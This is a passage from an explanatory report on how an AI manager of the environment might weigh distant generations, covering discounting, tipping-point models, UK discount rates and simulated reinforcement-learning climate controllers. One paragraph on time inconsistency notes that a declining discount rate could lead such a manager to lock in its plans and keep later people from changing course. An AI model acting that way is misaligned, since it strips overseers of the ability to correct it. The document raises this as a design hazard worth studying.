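The number of steps may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 in steps of 0.133 seconds. Its γ of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about three minutes. When the developers resumed training with longer horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, the system won more often, though with diminishing returns. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 steps, and a manager that acts once a month would need 12,000 for a 1,000-year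 horizon, about twice as many. But OpenAI Five could learn by playing many games, while an AI manager could repeat a thousand years of the Earth's history only in simulation.

### A model with one tipping element

A long horizon should make an optimiser more careful with an environment that could collapse. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens. Their Markov decision process has a prosperous state and a degraded one, like the forest example, but a degraded environment can recover. In the prosperous state, the optimiser can put low pressure on the environment, which earns a reward r_l without risk, or high pressure, which earns a larger reward r_h but has a probability δ of causing a collapse in each time step. If the environment collapses, the optimiser earns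 nothing in that step and the environment becomes degraded.

The degraded state yields no reward. Under low pressure, the environment has a probability ρ of recovering from it in each step, and under high pressure it never recovers. The team compared two policies that differ only while the environment is prosperous, when the risky policy applies high pressure and the cautious policy applies low pressure.

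They judged each policy in three ways:

- A policy is **optimal** if its value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy.
- A policy is **sustainable** if every state that it eventually visits has a value of at least r_min, a minimum that people choose.
- A policy is **safe** if every state that it eventually visits lies in the safe operating space, the set of environmental states that people judge to be a safe distance from dangerous thresholds. Here this is the prosperous state alone.

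Value means the discounted sum of rewards divided by the sum of the discount weights, so it is a weighted average reward per step. Starting from the prosperous state, the cautious policy earns r_l at every step, so its value there is r_l for any γ.

The risky policy takes two equations, one for each state:

- V_prosperous = (1−δ)[(1−γ)r_h + γV_prosperous] + δγV_degraded
- V_degraded = γ[ρV_prosperous + (1−ρ)V_degraded]

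The first says that the environment either survives the step and pays r_h, or collapses and pays nothing. The second says that a degraded environment either recovers or stays as it is. Solving them together gives

V_prosperous = r_h(1−δ)(1−(1−ρ)γ) / (1−(1−δ−ρ)γ)

The risky policy is optimal when this is larger than r_l.

### When caution becomes optimal

Suppose that a step is one year, the risk of collapse is 2% a year (δ = 0.02), recovery practically never happens (ρ = 0), and caution earns half as much per year as risk-taking (r_l = 0.5 r_h). The cautious policy is then worth 0.50 r_h.

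At γ = 0.95, the risky policy is worth 0.71 r_h and is optimal, even though the environment has only a 13% chance of still being prosperous after a century. At γ = 0.99, the risky policy is worth 0.33 r_h and caution is optimal. The optimal policy switches from risky to cautious just below γ = 0.98, at a horizon of about 50 years.

Setting the two values equal, with ρ at 0, shows where the 50 years come from:

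horizon needed = (1−δ)/δ × (r_h − r_l)/r_l

The first factor is the average number of years before a collapse, which is 49 here. The second is the reward lost through caution divided by the reward kept. When caution halves the reward, this ratio is 1, so the planner needs a horizon of about 49 years. The required horizon would fall to 12 years if caution reduced the reward by only a fifth, and rise to 114 years if it reduced the reward by 70%.

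Under this rule, an optimiser needs a longer horizon to guard against slower dangers. With a 0.1% yearly risk, collapse takes about 1,000 years on average. If caution halves the reward, only an optimiser with a horizon of about 1,000 years or more will choose it. An optimiser with γ = 0.99 therefore protects the environment from a 2% yearly risk but accepts a 0.1% yearly risk of equally permanent ruin.

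### Patience without safety

In the model, an AI manager can remain unsafe however high designers set γ. This happens, for example, when the other numbers stay the same but a degraded environment has a 20% chance of recovering each year.

| Yearly chance of recovery (ρ) | γ | Value of risk | Value of caution | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.71 r_h | 0.50 r_h | Risky |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.33 r_h | 0.50 r_h | Cautious |
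| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.91 r_h | 0.50 r_h | Risky |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.89 r_h | 0.50 r_h | Risky |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.89 r_h | 0.50 r_h | Risky |

With no discounting (γ = 1), the optimiser gives every year equal weight. Even so, it chooses a risky policy, under which the environment repeatedly collapses and is degraded for about one year in eleven, because the good years outweigh the bad ones. If caution still halves the reward, the risky policy remains optimal whenever the environment typically recovers within about 47 years.

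A higher discount factor γ cannot change this result. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, and that the optimal policies are the same for every γ above it. The threshold is about 0.98 in the example without recovery. In the example with recovery, taking the risk is optimal at every γ.

Whether this is a bad outcome depends on what a collapse involves. Some people would accept a fishery closing for five years in exchange for a higher average. The objection is that an average doesn't show who bears the loss, since the people alive during a collapse get nothing.

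The paper's sustainability test does not fully catch this either. With a minimum of 0.3 r_h and γ at 0.99, the risky policy with recovery passes, because the degraded state is worth 0.85 r_h. Nearly all of that value goes to people who live after the recovery. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles "weak sustainability", which reduces everything to one measure of value.

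If r_l is below the minimum that people find acceptable, the cautious policy is safe but not sustainable, because it keeps the environment intact but leaves people too poor. The team found policies for all eight combinations of passing and failing the three tests, so passing one test does not guarantee passing another.

As a fairly simple remedy, they propose searching for the highest welfare only among policies that are already safe and sustainable. In the example with recovery, this would force the cautious choice at any γ, but it would also lower the average reward from 0.89 r_h to 0.50 r_h. A designer would have to justify that loss, and the justification is strong if a collapse would be intolerable or if people doubt the estimate of the recovery rate.

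The team also varied all five quantities in the model evenly between 0 and 1 to see how often the three standards disagree. In the most common disagreement, the policy was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. This is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in the real world, because half of the sampled cases had γ below 0.5, which is a horizon of less than two steps.

### Climate, fisheries and farming

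Barfuss and colleagues then placed three real systems in the model, using rough estimates of how long each takes to collapse and recover. They considered values of γ from 0.95 to 0.99, or horizons of 20 to 100 years, and set the reward for cautious action at 30% to 70% of the reward for risky action. The table's horizon column applies their formula with the cautious reward at half the risky one.

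| System | Time to collapse | Time to recover | Horizon at which caution becomes optimal | Policy that optimisation favours, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, fast collapse | 20 years | Practically never | 20 years | Cautious |
| Climate, slow collapse | 50 years | Practically never | 50 years | Probably risky |
| Fisheries | 20 years | 50 years | 31 years | Unclear |
| Farming | 100 years | 300 years | 149 years | Very likely risky |

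The horizon column explains most of the paper's verdicts. Farmland degrades so slowly that caution is optimal only at horizons of about 150 years or more, longer than any the team considered. For fisheries, the switch to caution falls within the horizons they considered, so the answer depends on the exact γ and on exactly how much reward caution gives up. The team estimated that the climate would collapse in 30 to 50 years if emissions continue as usual, and for collapse times in that range the optimal policy may or may not be cautious.

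These readings are illustrations, according to the paper, not a climate forecast. The model has one tipping element, while the real climate has several that interact. The fishery figure relies on Baltic cod, which were abundant from about 1970 to 1990, and the collapse time for farming comes from Western Australia's wheat-growing region. Estimates of soil recovery time range from 20 to 1,000 years.

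The planner's problem is also easier in the model than in reality. The optimiser knows δ and ρ exactly, but nobody knows where most real thresholds lie. The model also applies the loss at the moment of collapse, though an ice sheet could pass its threshold centuries before most of the sea-level rise. At γ = 0.99, a 300-year delay would reduce the weight of that loss to about 5%, so discounting would favour risk even more than it does in the model.

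Finally, the model has a single decision-maker. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) considers many actors who share one environment and each gain by overusing it. Caring more about the future can make cooperation the better choice if the collapse is severe enough and far enough away. Under other conditions, even strong concern for the future does not produce cooperation. Several AI managers working for rival governments could therefore each have a long horizon and still cause a collapse together.

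### Tenants and owners

A planner's horizon can also end on a fixed date. *Social-Ecological Feedbacks Drive Tipping Points in Farming System Diversification* (Chapman, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2022) models farmers who decide how much to invest in practices such as hedgerows, compost and cover crops. The farmer pays at once, but the soil and wildlife respond gradually. Each year, the ecosystem's state moves a fraction of the way towards the level of investment, with some random variation. The farmer's reward is the benefit from that state minus the cost of the investment.

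The team solved this as a Markov decision process for two kinds of farmer. One owns the land or has a long lease, and plans over an indefinite future with discounting. The other is a tenant who plans over ten decisions and ignores everything after that. The longest farm leases in the United States run about ten years, and most run for one. Each simulation started with farms in a range of conditions and ran for 20 decisions.

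With the indefinite horizon, some farms ended up with rich ecosystems and others with poor ones. With the ten-year horizon, every farm ended up with a poor ecosystem, including those that had started in good condition.

Suppose that one unit of investment raises the farm's yearly benefit by 0.1 from next year, the boost fades by 10% a year, and the discount factor γ is 0.97. The investment is worth 0.76 to an owner who keeps the farm indefinitely. It is worth 0.54 to a tenant in the first year of a ten-year lease, and 0.26 when the tenant has three years left after the current one. If the investment costs 0.6, only the owner ever makes it, and does so every year.

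The split among the owners' farms is weaker evidence than the effect of tenancy. The paper's equations are linear, and alone would make the same investment best on every farm, whatever its condition. The split therefore probably depends on how the computer version limits the range of possible states. The effect of tenancy follows from the delay between cost and benefit, and it agrees with research on real farms that links secure tenure to sustainable practices. One Californian grower the team interviewed said the business had more hedgerows on ranches with long-term leases.

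Payments can partly make up for a short horizon. In the model, a subsidy that covered a fifth of the cost of the practices for ten years left more farms using them than one that covered the full cost for two years, although both paid out the same total before discounting. The improvement takes several years of investment to build up, and a two-year subsidy often ended too soon.

If an AI manager with a ten-year mandate had an objective that counted only the rewards within those ten years, it would, like a tenant, have little reason to protect what it leaves behind. It might also take less care of the environment as the end approached. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* describes this pattern in simulations of people who share a resource. Giving more weight to the future slowed or reversed overuse, but cooperation eroded towards the known final round and the resource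 collapsed. Scoring the manager on the condition of the environment it hands over would reduce its incentive to run the environment down, as long as the score reflects what that condition is worth to the people who come later.

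## Ways to weigh distant generations and what each one costs

The people who write an AI manager's objective must decide how much someone born in 2300, or in 3000, counts compared with someone alive today. Governments already make a smaller version of this decision when they compare the cost of a dam or a reactor with benefits that arrive decades later. They use a discount rate, a yearly percentage that sets how fast a benefit loses weight with delay. A rate of r is equivalent to a discount factor γ of 1/(1+r), so 3% a year means a γ of about 0.971 and an effective horizon of 34 years.

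### The Ramsey rule

Most economists start from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, give the simple version:

discount rate = δ + η × g

- δ is the rate of pure time preference. It lowers the weight of future welfare only because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
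- η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound adds half as much welfare for someone twice as rich.

With η at 1 and growth at 2% a year, a pound next year goes to people who are 2% richer, so it adds about 2% less welfare. Adding a δ of 0.5% gives a discount rate of 2.5%.

The right discount rate for an AI manager depends on what its reward measures. If the reward is money, the whole formula applies. If the reward is welfare, the designers should use δ alone, because the reward already reflects how rich people are. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance, similarly discounts health effects at 1.5% and most other effects at 3.5%, because an extra year of life is worth no less to richer people.

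Continued growth is a doubtful assumption over a thousand years. At 1.5% a year, consumption per person would become about three million times as large. If growth stopped after two centuries, the η × g term would be zero from then on. If environmental damage made people poorer by 1% a year, with η at 1.25 and δ at 0.5%, the discount rate would be −0.75%, and later losses would count for more than present losses of the same size. A manager whose actions affect growth therefore can't treat the discount rate as fixed.

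### Whether later welfare should count for less

Ramsey thought δ should be zero, and blamed pure time preference on a weak imagination. A person's date of birth seems no better a reason than their place of birth for counting their suffering less. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the UK government on the economics of climate change, took nearly the same view. It set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance of human extinction, and its central discount rate was 1.4%.

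The American economist William Nordhaus objected that a discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments, and used a long-term rate of 4.5%. At that rate, avoiding £1 million of damage a century from now is worth about £12,000 today, compared with about £249,000 at Stern's rate.

Nordhaus makes a serious argument that spending on low-return climate projects may leave a society's descendants poorer than they could have been. A sum invested at 4.5% a year grows about 82-fold in a century, compared with four-fold at 1.4%. But the argument requires someone to make the better investment, keep it going and pass the proceeds to the people harmed by climate change. Nobody can guarantee that for a thousand years, and no amount of money could restore a lost ice sheet.

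If δ is zero and people are not getting richer, any permanent benefit, however small, eventually outweighs any sacrifice today, so the present generation could owe nearly everything it has to its successors. A positive δ limits this obligation, but crudely. At 0.5% a year, one person today counts as much as about 150 people a thousand years from now, and at 1.5%, as much as nearly three million. Growth gives a better reason for restraint, because if later generations are richer, η limits what the poorer present generation owes them.

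### Expert opinion and official rates

Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 academics who had published on discounting what discount rate they would recommend for projects with effects beyond 100 years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. For δ, the rate of pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, so the survey did not support the IPCC's 2014 claim of a broad consensus on a δ at or near zero.

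Two experts can agree on a 2% discount rate and still disagree about the distant future. One might set δ at zero, η at 1 and growth at 2%, while another sets δ at 1.5%, η at 0.5 and growth at 1%. If growth then stopped for good, the first expert's rate would fall to zero and the second's to 1.5%. An AI manager therefore needs the separate terms as well as the total. Even these may not be enough, since most of the experts recommended a different rate from the one the simple rule gave with their own numbers. Many wanted to allow for uncertainty or for environmental goods becoming scarcer.

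The United Kingdom changed its official discount rate in 2026. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommended the lower rates in the table. Each rate applies to a range of years counted from the date of the decision.

| Years ahead | Treasury guidance, February 2026 | Recommended, standard projects | Recommended, social insurance projects |
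|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | Outside the calculation | Separate welfare analysis | Separate welfare analysis |

The review starts from the Ramsey rule, with δ at 0.5%, η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5%. It subtracts 0.5 percentage points because a rare economic disaster could leave future people much poorer, for a discount rate of 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice, the reviewers settle on 2%. They then add 1 percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well.

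Social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparedness, pay off most when society is in trouble, so the review subtracts 0.5 points for them instead.

According to the University of York (2026), the government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% and accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. £100 in a century would be worth £7.78 today under the full recommended schedule, compared with £5.08 under the February guidance.

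Neither schedule extends to the year 3000. Under the February guidance, officials were also asked to repeat the calculation for projects longer than 50 years with δ at zero, using rates that fall to 0.86% after year 300. The gap between the two results shows how much the answer depends on pure time preference. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and have officials report the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can debate fairness separately. They warn that, over very long spans, small changes in the assumptions produce very different schedules. This problem would be greater for an AI manager with a thousand-year plan.

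Risk can also enter through the model of the world, where a debate about the discount rate alone would miss it. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, estimated the damage from an extra tonne of carbon emitted in 2005. Letting productivity vary unpredictably raised the estimate by 65%, to $61, and adding a climate tipping element raised it to $125.

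### Why an uncertain rate should fall

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to use lower discount rates for more distant years. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 5% forever, with even odds. The planner should average the weights that the two rates produce, which gives a different result from using the average rate of 3%.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Single rate with the same weight |
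|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | Practically 0 | 0.00002 | 1.1% |

Economists call the rate in the last column the certainty-equivalent rate. It falls because, after a century or two, almost all of the average comes from the 1% case. A benefit in 1,000 years counts about 160 million times as much as it would at a constant 3%, but still very little.

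The argument depends on the uncertainty lasting. If the rate switched at random between 1% and 5% each year, the high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent rate would be about 2.96% at every horizon. Freeman and Groom found a similar pattern in British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too brief to justify much of a decline in the rate. Only the possibility of a lasting change in growth justified a larger decline, of about 0.75 percentage points over a century and little more after that.

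The economist Christian Gollier noticed that the same odds can lead to the opposite conclusion. A pound invested for 100 years grows to £2.70 at 1% or about £131.50 at 5%. The average is £67, which implies a rate of 4.3%, and this rate rises over longer periods. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. They showed that the long-run rate declines towards its lowest possible value when people adjust their saving to the rate they face and the planner accounts for how much an extra pound is worth to them in each case.

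### Plans that a planner later abandons

A declining discount rate can make a planner reverse its own decisions even when it has learned nothing new. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem, now called time inconsistency, in the 1950s. The review's recommended rates for standard projects are enough to cause it.

Suppose an AI manager in 2030 considers a plan to pay 100 in 2060 to restore a wetland, which would bring a single benefit of 225 in 2090. The years between payment and benefit are 31 to 60 years after 2030, so the discount rate for them is 2.5%. At that rate, one unit in 2090 is worth 0.477 units in 2060. The benefit is therefore worth 107 in 2060, which is more than the payment, so the manager approves the plan.

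In 2060 the manager runs the calculation again. The 30 years to 2090 now start immediately, so the manager discounts them at 3%. A unit in 2090 counts 0.412 times as much as a unit in 2060, so the benefit is worth 93, and the manager cancels the project.

If the rates had been tied to calendar dates, the manager would have kept its plan. With 3% up to 2060 and 2.5% afterwards, the benefit is worth 107 at the time of payment whether the manager calculates in 2030 or in 2060. Fixed dates make sense when the reason for a lower rate applies to a particular period, such as an expected slowdown in growth after 2060. A constant rate also avoids the problem, and Strotz showed that it is the only solution if weights depend only on distance from the present.

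Weitzman's declining rate does not have to cause inconsistency either. If the manager learns by 2060 that the true rate is 5%, cancelling the project is a sensible response to evidence. Its plans become inconsistent if it learns nothing and still restarts the schedule at the initial rate every time it plans.

Strotz considered two remedies. A planner can limit itself to plans it expects to carry out, which here means giving up on the wetland, or it can bind itself in advance. In 2030 the manager would gain by paying up to about 3 to make the 2060 payment impossible to cancel. A declining rate can therefore give an AI manager a reason to stop whoever is in charge later from changing course, including people who might have good reasons to do so.

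### Planning without discounting

A manager that gives every year equal weight has no conflict between its earlier and later plans, but its total reward may be infinite under every policy. Mathematicians have proposed several ways to compare policies anyway. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, uses a small example in which one decision fixes everything that follows. Here it is a choice between two ways of harvesting a field:

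- Option A yields 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on for ever.
- Option B yields 1.5 in the first year, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on for ever.

The simplest comparison uses the long-run average reward, which is 1 a year for both options. It would still be 1 if option B yielded a million in the first year, because any finite gain or loss averages to zero over an infinite future. A manager with this objective has no reason to avoid ten thousand years of famine if the harvests eventually recover.

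Under overtaking, one policy is at least as good as another if its running total of reward is at least as high at every horizon beyond some point. This counts the famine, but it often can't rank two policies, as in the example, where neither option's total stays ahead.

| Total after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Option B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
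| A's lead | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Average overtaking settles such cases by averaging the lead over time. A's average lead approaches −0.5, so B is better. B is also better under Blackwell optimality, a criterion that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it stays optimal at every γ above the threshold that Grand-Clément and Petrik describe. Such a policy also has the highest possible long-run average.

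A manager might instead aim only to avoid one disastrous state, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Over an infinite future, a constant yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 2% both make collapse certain, so the eventual probability doesn't distinguish between them. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) instead compare strategies at all long but finite horizons. The lower risk is clearly better on this test. Within a century, it gives a 10% chance of collapse, compared with 87% for the higher risk.

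Some pairs of strategies still have no winner. One of the team's examples, recast as a danger to avoid, compares a 50% risk at every step with risks of 0, 87.5% and 0 in a repeating cycle. The cycle is safer after one step, the constant risk is safer after two, and they are equally safe after three, when the pattern repeats. The team also proves that in some problems every strategy is overtaken by another. When transition probabilities are random, however, one fixed policy almost always beats every other fixed policy, so ties of this kind may be rare in practice.

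### Treating infinitely many generations equally

The deeper source of these difficulties is a pair of demands that seem reasonable for any ranking of possible futures. Equal treatment means that swapping the welfare of two generations does not change a future's rank. Sensitivity means that making one generation better off, and none worse off, always counts as an improvement.

Equal treatment has to be limited to rearrangements of finitely many generations. Suppose that good and bad lives alternate from one generation to the next, in the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Giving the second generation a good life instead of a bad one is clearly an improvement. But both futures contain infinitely many good and bad lives, so reshuffling infinitely many generations turns one into the other. If a ranking treated all such reshuffles as equally good, it would have to rank the two futures equally despite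 the improvement.

In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that, even with the weaker demand, no complete ranking of infinite futures can satisfy equal treatment and sensitivity and also be continuous. Continuity roughly means that tiny changes in every generation's welfare never suddenly reverse the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in 2003 and proved that no numerical score can satisfy the other two demands. Their proof constructs so many pairs of futures, each needing a separate gap between its scores, that the gaps cannot all fit on the number line.

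This matters for AI because a standard optimiser maximises a number. But the results still allow several alternatives. Complete rankings without a score exist in principle, although Jonsson notes that nobody can write one down explicitly, even for futures made only of 0s and 1s. Incomplete rankings such as overtaking are easy to state.

The most useful exception for an AI manager is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where average overtaking can rank any two policies that choose actions by the current state alone. Jonsson proves that if a ranking meets five conditions, including equal treatment and sensitivity, then a policy that is best among these under that ranking is also best among them under average overtaking. An AI manager can therefore still plan fairly within a finite model, even though the impossibility results show that no one can extend a fair score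 to every conceivable infinite future.

Another reply is that the future is finite, since the Earth will not stay habitable forever. A plain sum over a finite number of generations treats them all equally and counts every improvement, but the best plan may depend on the end date, which nobody knows.

### One restoration project under each rule

Suppose an AI manager could restore a drained peatland for 100 units today, and the restored land would yield benefits of 2.5 units a year forever. The table assumes that the undiscounted methods count each unit as welfare with the same value in every year.

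| Method | Present value of benefits | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 4.5%, as Nordhaus used | 56 | Rejects the project |
| Constant 1.4%, as Stern used | 179 | Restores the land |
| Recommended UK rates, standard, first 125 years | 87 | Rejects the project |
| Recommended UK rates, social insurance, first 125 years | 160 | Restores the land |
| Even odds of 1% and 5% for ever | 150 | Restores the land |
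| Long-run average reward | No finite value | Restores it at any finite cost, but has no reason to hurry |
| Overtaking or Blackwell optimality | No finite value | Restores it now, because benefits exceed costs after 40 years |
| Lowest risk of collapse at all long horizons | Does not apply | Restores it only if this lowers the risk, whatever the cost |

Under the UK rates, the decision depends on whether officials classify the peatland as social insurance. That would be reasonable if the land mainly prevented floods in disaster years, but hard to defend if people mainly used it for walking.

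If officials extended the last standard rate, 2.25%, forever, the benefits would be worth 92 and the manager would still refuse to start today. Yet it would approve a plan to start in 30 years, because the benefits would be worth 104 at the time of payment. Each time 30 years passed, it would refuse again and approve another plan for 30 years later, so the land would stay drained.

A manager that maximises the long-run average would not care whether it restored the land today or in 10,000 years. If the benefits lasted a million years and then stopped, it would not care whether the land was restored at all. Overtaking avoids both mistakes, but it can postpone restoration forever when waiting increases the benefit. If each year of preparation raised the permanent benefit by 2%, waiting one more year would always give a higher running total after about 51 years, so the manager would never begin.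 With a constant 3% discount rate, it would wait 65 years, until the benefit reached 9 a year, and then restore the land.

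## AI controllers in simulated environments and the limits of long-range models

Weighting distant generations fairly is of little use if an AI manager cannot predict how its actions will affect them. Researchers have tested planetary controllers only in simulations, where mistakes harm nobody and a computer can simulate a century quickly.

### Learning to keep the world within limits

*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to have a reinforcement learning system govern two small models of the world's climate and economy. The simpler model has three variables: the extra carbon in the atmosphere, yearly economic output, and accumulated know-how in renewable energy. At each step, the system could halve the economy's basic growth rate from 3% to 1.5%, support renewables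 through taxes or subsidies, do both, or do neither. It had to keep the extra carbon below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion a year.

The team tried two rewards. One gave 1 point for every step within both limits and 0 otherwise, and the other gave more points the further the world was from the limits. After thousands of practice runs, the system found safe routes that an earlier study, using a coarser mathematical search, had ruled out. It slowed growth and supported renewables at first, then ended the slowdown in time to keep output above the minimum.

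With the distance reward, the trained system always reached a region where management could stop because the world would stay within the limits without it. With the simpler reward, it sometimes settled in a fossil-fuelled region close to the limits, where it had to keep intervening forever and could no longer reach the first region. Both outcomes earn the full reward under the simpler scheme, but in the second, every later generation must continue the interventions, much like aerosol cooling without carbon removal.

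The larger model has seven variables, including population, temperature and the carbon stored on land and underground. The team ran it for up to 500 simulated years because some runs that seemed to have settled crossed a limit much later. Early in training, the system often did nothing between years 20 and 60, which looked harmless until carbon crossed its limit some time after year 100. The system learned to act early enough only after many more practice runs.

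The discount factor γ was 0.96, which gives an effective horizon of only 25 steps. That can be enough under the simple reward because acting early carries no penalty, so even a tiny weight on a distant loss can determine the choice. A real manager would have to give something up to act early, and might need a much higher γ.

The success rate in the larger model fell again as training continued. Strnad and colleagues suspect that the stored experience from which the system learns had filled up with uneventful later years, crowding out the early years when the decisive choices occur. Random measurement errors also sharply reduced performance in this model, but missing measurements did less harm. A system given only population, capital and renewable know-how eventually did about as well as one given all the variables, though it took longer to learn.

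### Spending early to avoid a tipping point

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller trained to protect an ecosystem whose surroundings worsen a little each year. The controller observes one number, the ecosystem's condition. Past a threshold, the ecosystem drops abruptly into a poor condition, and it recovers only if the surroundings improve well beyond the point at which it collapsed.

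Each year the controller chooses how much conservation effort to fund. The reward is the benefit from the ecosystem minus the cost of conservation, which rises with the square of the effort.

The team compared the learned policy with a common-sense rule that exactly offsets each year's decline. In 100 simulated runs, the rule held the ecosystem close to the threshold. Random shocks eventually pushed most runs over it, and the rule's constant effort was then too weak to reverse the collapse. The learned policy spent heavily at first to move the ecosystem further from danger. It earned less than the rule early on but overtook it by about step 200, so anyone who judged the policies only on their early decades would have picked the worse one.

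In 3 of the 100 runs, the ecosystem degraded so far that the learned policy stopped intervening to rescue it. Stopping may be correct under the reward, but people who valued the ecosystem for its own sake might disagree. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also found kinks in the policy that suggest it was not yet optimal.

In the same paper, a controller trained to set fishing quotas did nearly as well as the mathematically optimal policy. The team then gave it the recorded stock sizes of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. In most years, the controller would have set quotas much lower than the actual catches, and it would eventually have closed the fishery, but nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

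### Controllers for aerosol cooling

Control engineers worked on aerosol cooling before anyone applied machine learning to it. Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, used a climate model with a single state variable, global average temperature. They looked for the plan for controlling the aerosol layer's reflectivity from 2020 to 2100 that minimised total squared reflectivity while making the temperature in 2100 equal to that in 2020.

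In the paper's highest-emission scenario, the planet would warm by 3.8°C over the period without intervention. The optimal plan does almost nothing for decades, then doubles the layer roughly every four years until it holds 42.5 million tonnes of particles in 2100. Putting the paper's numbers into its equations shows the temperature peaking at about 2.8°C above the 2020 level around 2086, then returning to that level in 14 years. This would be terrible for anyone alive in the 2080s, but the plan is optimal because the objective includes the particles in every year and the temperature only in the last one.

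In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) argued that research of this kind let controllers adjust too few variables. They proposed a learning system that would act once a year across 73 latitude bands, in ten-year runs. The reward would depend on the worst-affected cell on the map, so the system could not sacrifice one region to improve the average. They did not report a trained controller.

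*Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained system that controls how aerosol is distributed in an idealised global climate model. The system learned stable and plausible strategies within several dozen simulations, which matters because a detailed climate model is too slow for the thousands of practice runs that Strnad and colleagues used. Quan and colleagues also found that the best strategy depends on when the cooling starts.

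The newest controller uses gradients instead of trial and error. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) used an atmospheric model from which a computer can calculate these gradients, which measure how much a small change in each control would alter the result. They warmed the whole ocean surface by 4°C and gave the controller five bands of ocean to cool. It chose a new setting for each band every eight days. The goal was to return temperatures over land to those of the unwarmed climate, with a small penalty for large or sudden interventions.

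Land temperatures came close to the target after about ten weeks. In the second year of the two-year runs, the controller removed about 92% of the warming over land. A version that targeted only the average land temperature did equally well on that average but dried out the equator, while the version that targeted the whole map of land temperatures also brought rainfall close to normal.

Holding each band at its average setting worked as well as changing the settings every eight days. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the climate needs frequent adjustment, though it is good evidence that the method can find an effective pattern of cooling.

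The four studies in the table show a trade-off between the length of a simulation and its detail.

| Study | Description of the simulated world | Simulated time | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strnad and colleagues | 3 or 7 variables | Up to 500 years | Random events and separate countries |
| Lapeyrolerie and colleagues | An ecosystem's condition and its worsening surroundings | At least 200 steps | Individual species, and doubt about which model is right |
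| Soldatenko and Yusupov | Global average temperature | 80 years | Regions, rainfall and the deep ocean |
| Dubey and colleagues | A global atmosphere of about 37,000 grid boxes | 2 to 3 years | The aerosols themselves, the ocean's response and limits on deployment |

### Correcting a wrong model with measurements

A controller can correct for an imperfect model by measuring the results of its actions and adjusting. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control. An open-loop controller calculates its whole plan from a model and never checks the results.

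Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, criticises economists' climate models for being open-loop. He compares three of them on the same middle-of-the-road scenario. Their totals for energy use differ by only about 12%, but coal supplies 235 exajoules in one and 510 in another. A government that followed one model's plan without checking the results would be relying heavily on its choice of model.

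Simulated feedback controllers for aerosol cooling typically use four injection sites, at 15° and 30° north and south. They track the global average temperature and the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. The controller compares these measurements with their targets and adjusts the injections according to the present error and the sum of past errors, without maximising a reward.

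Suppose a manager wants 0.5°C of cooling, but the particles are only half as effective as its model predicts. A fixed plan would leave 0.25°C of unwanted warming for as long as it ran. With feedback, the manager measures the remaining warming each year and adds the dose that its model predicts will remove it. Even if the model is never corrected, each added dose removes half of what remains, so the error falls from 0.25°C to 0.125°C, then to about 0.06°C, and is below 0.02°C by the fifth year.

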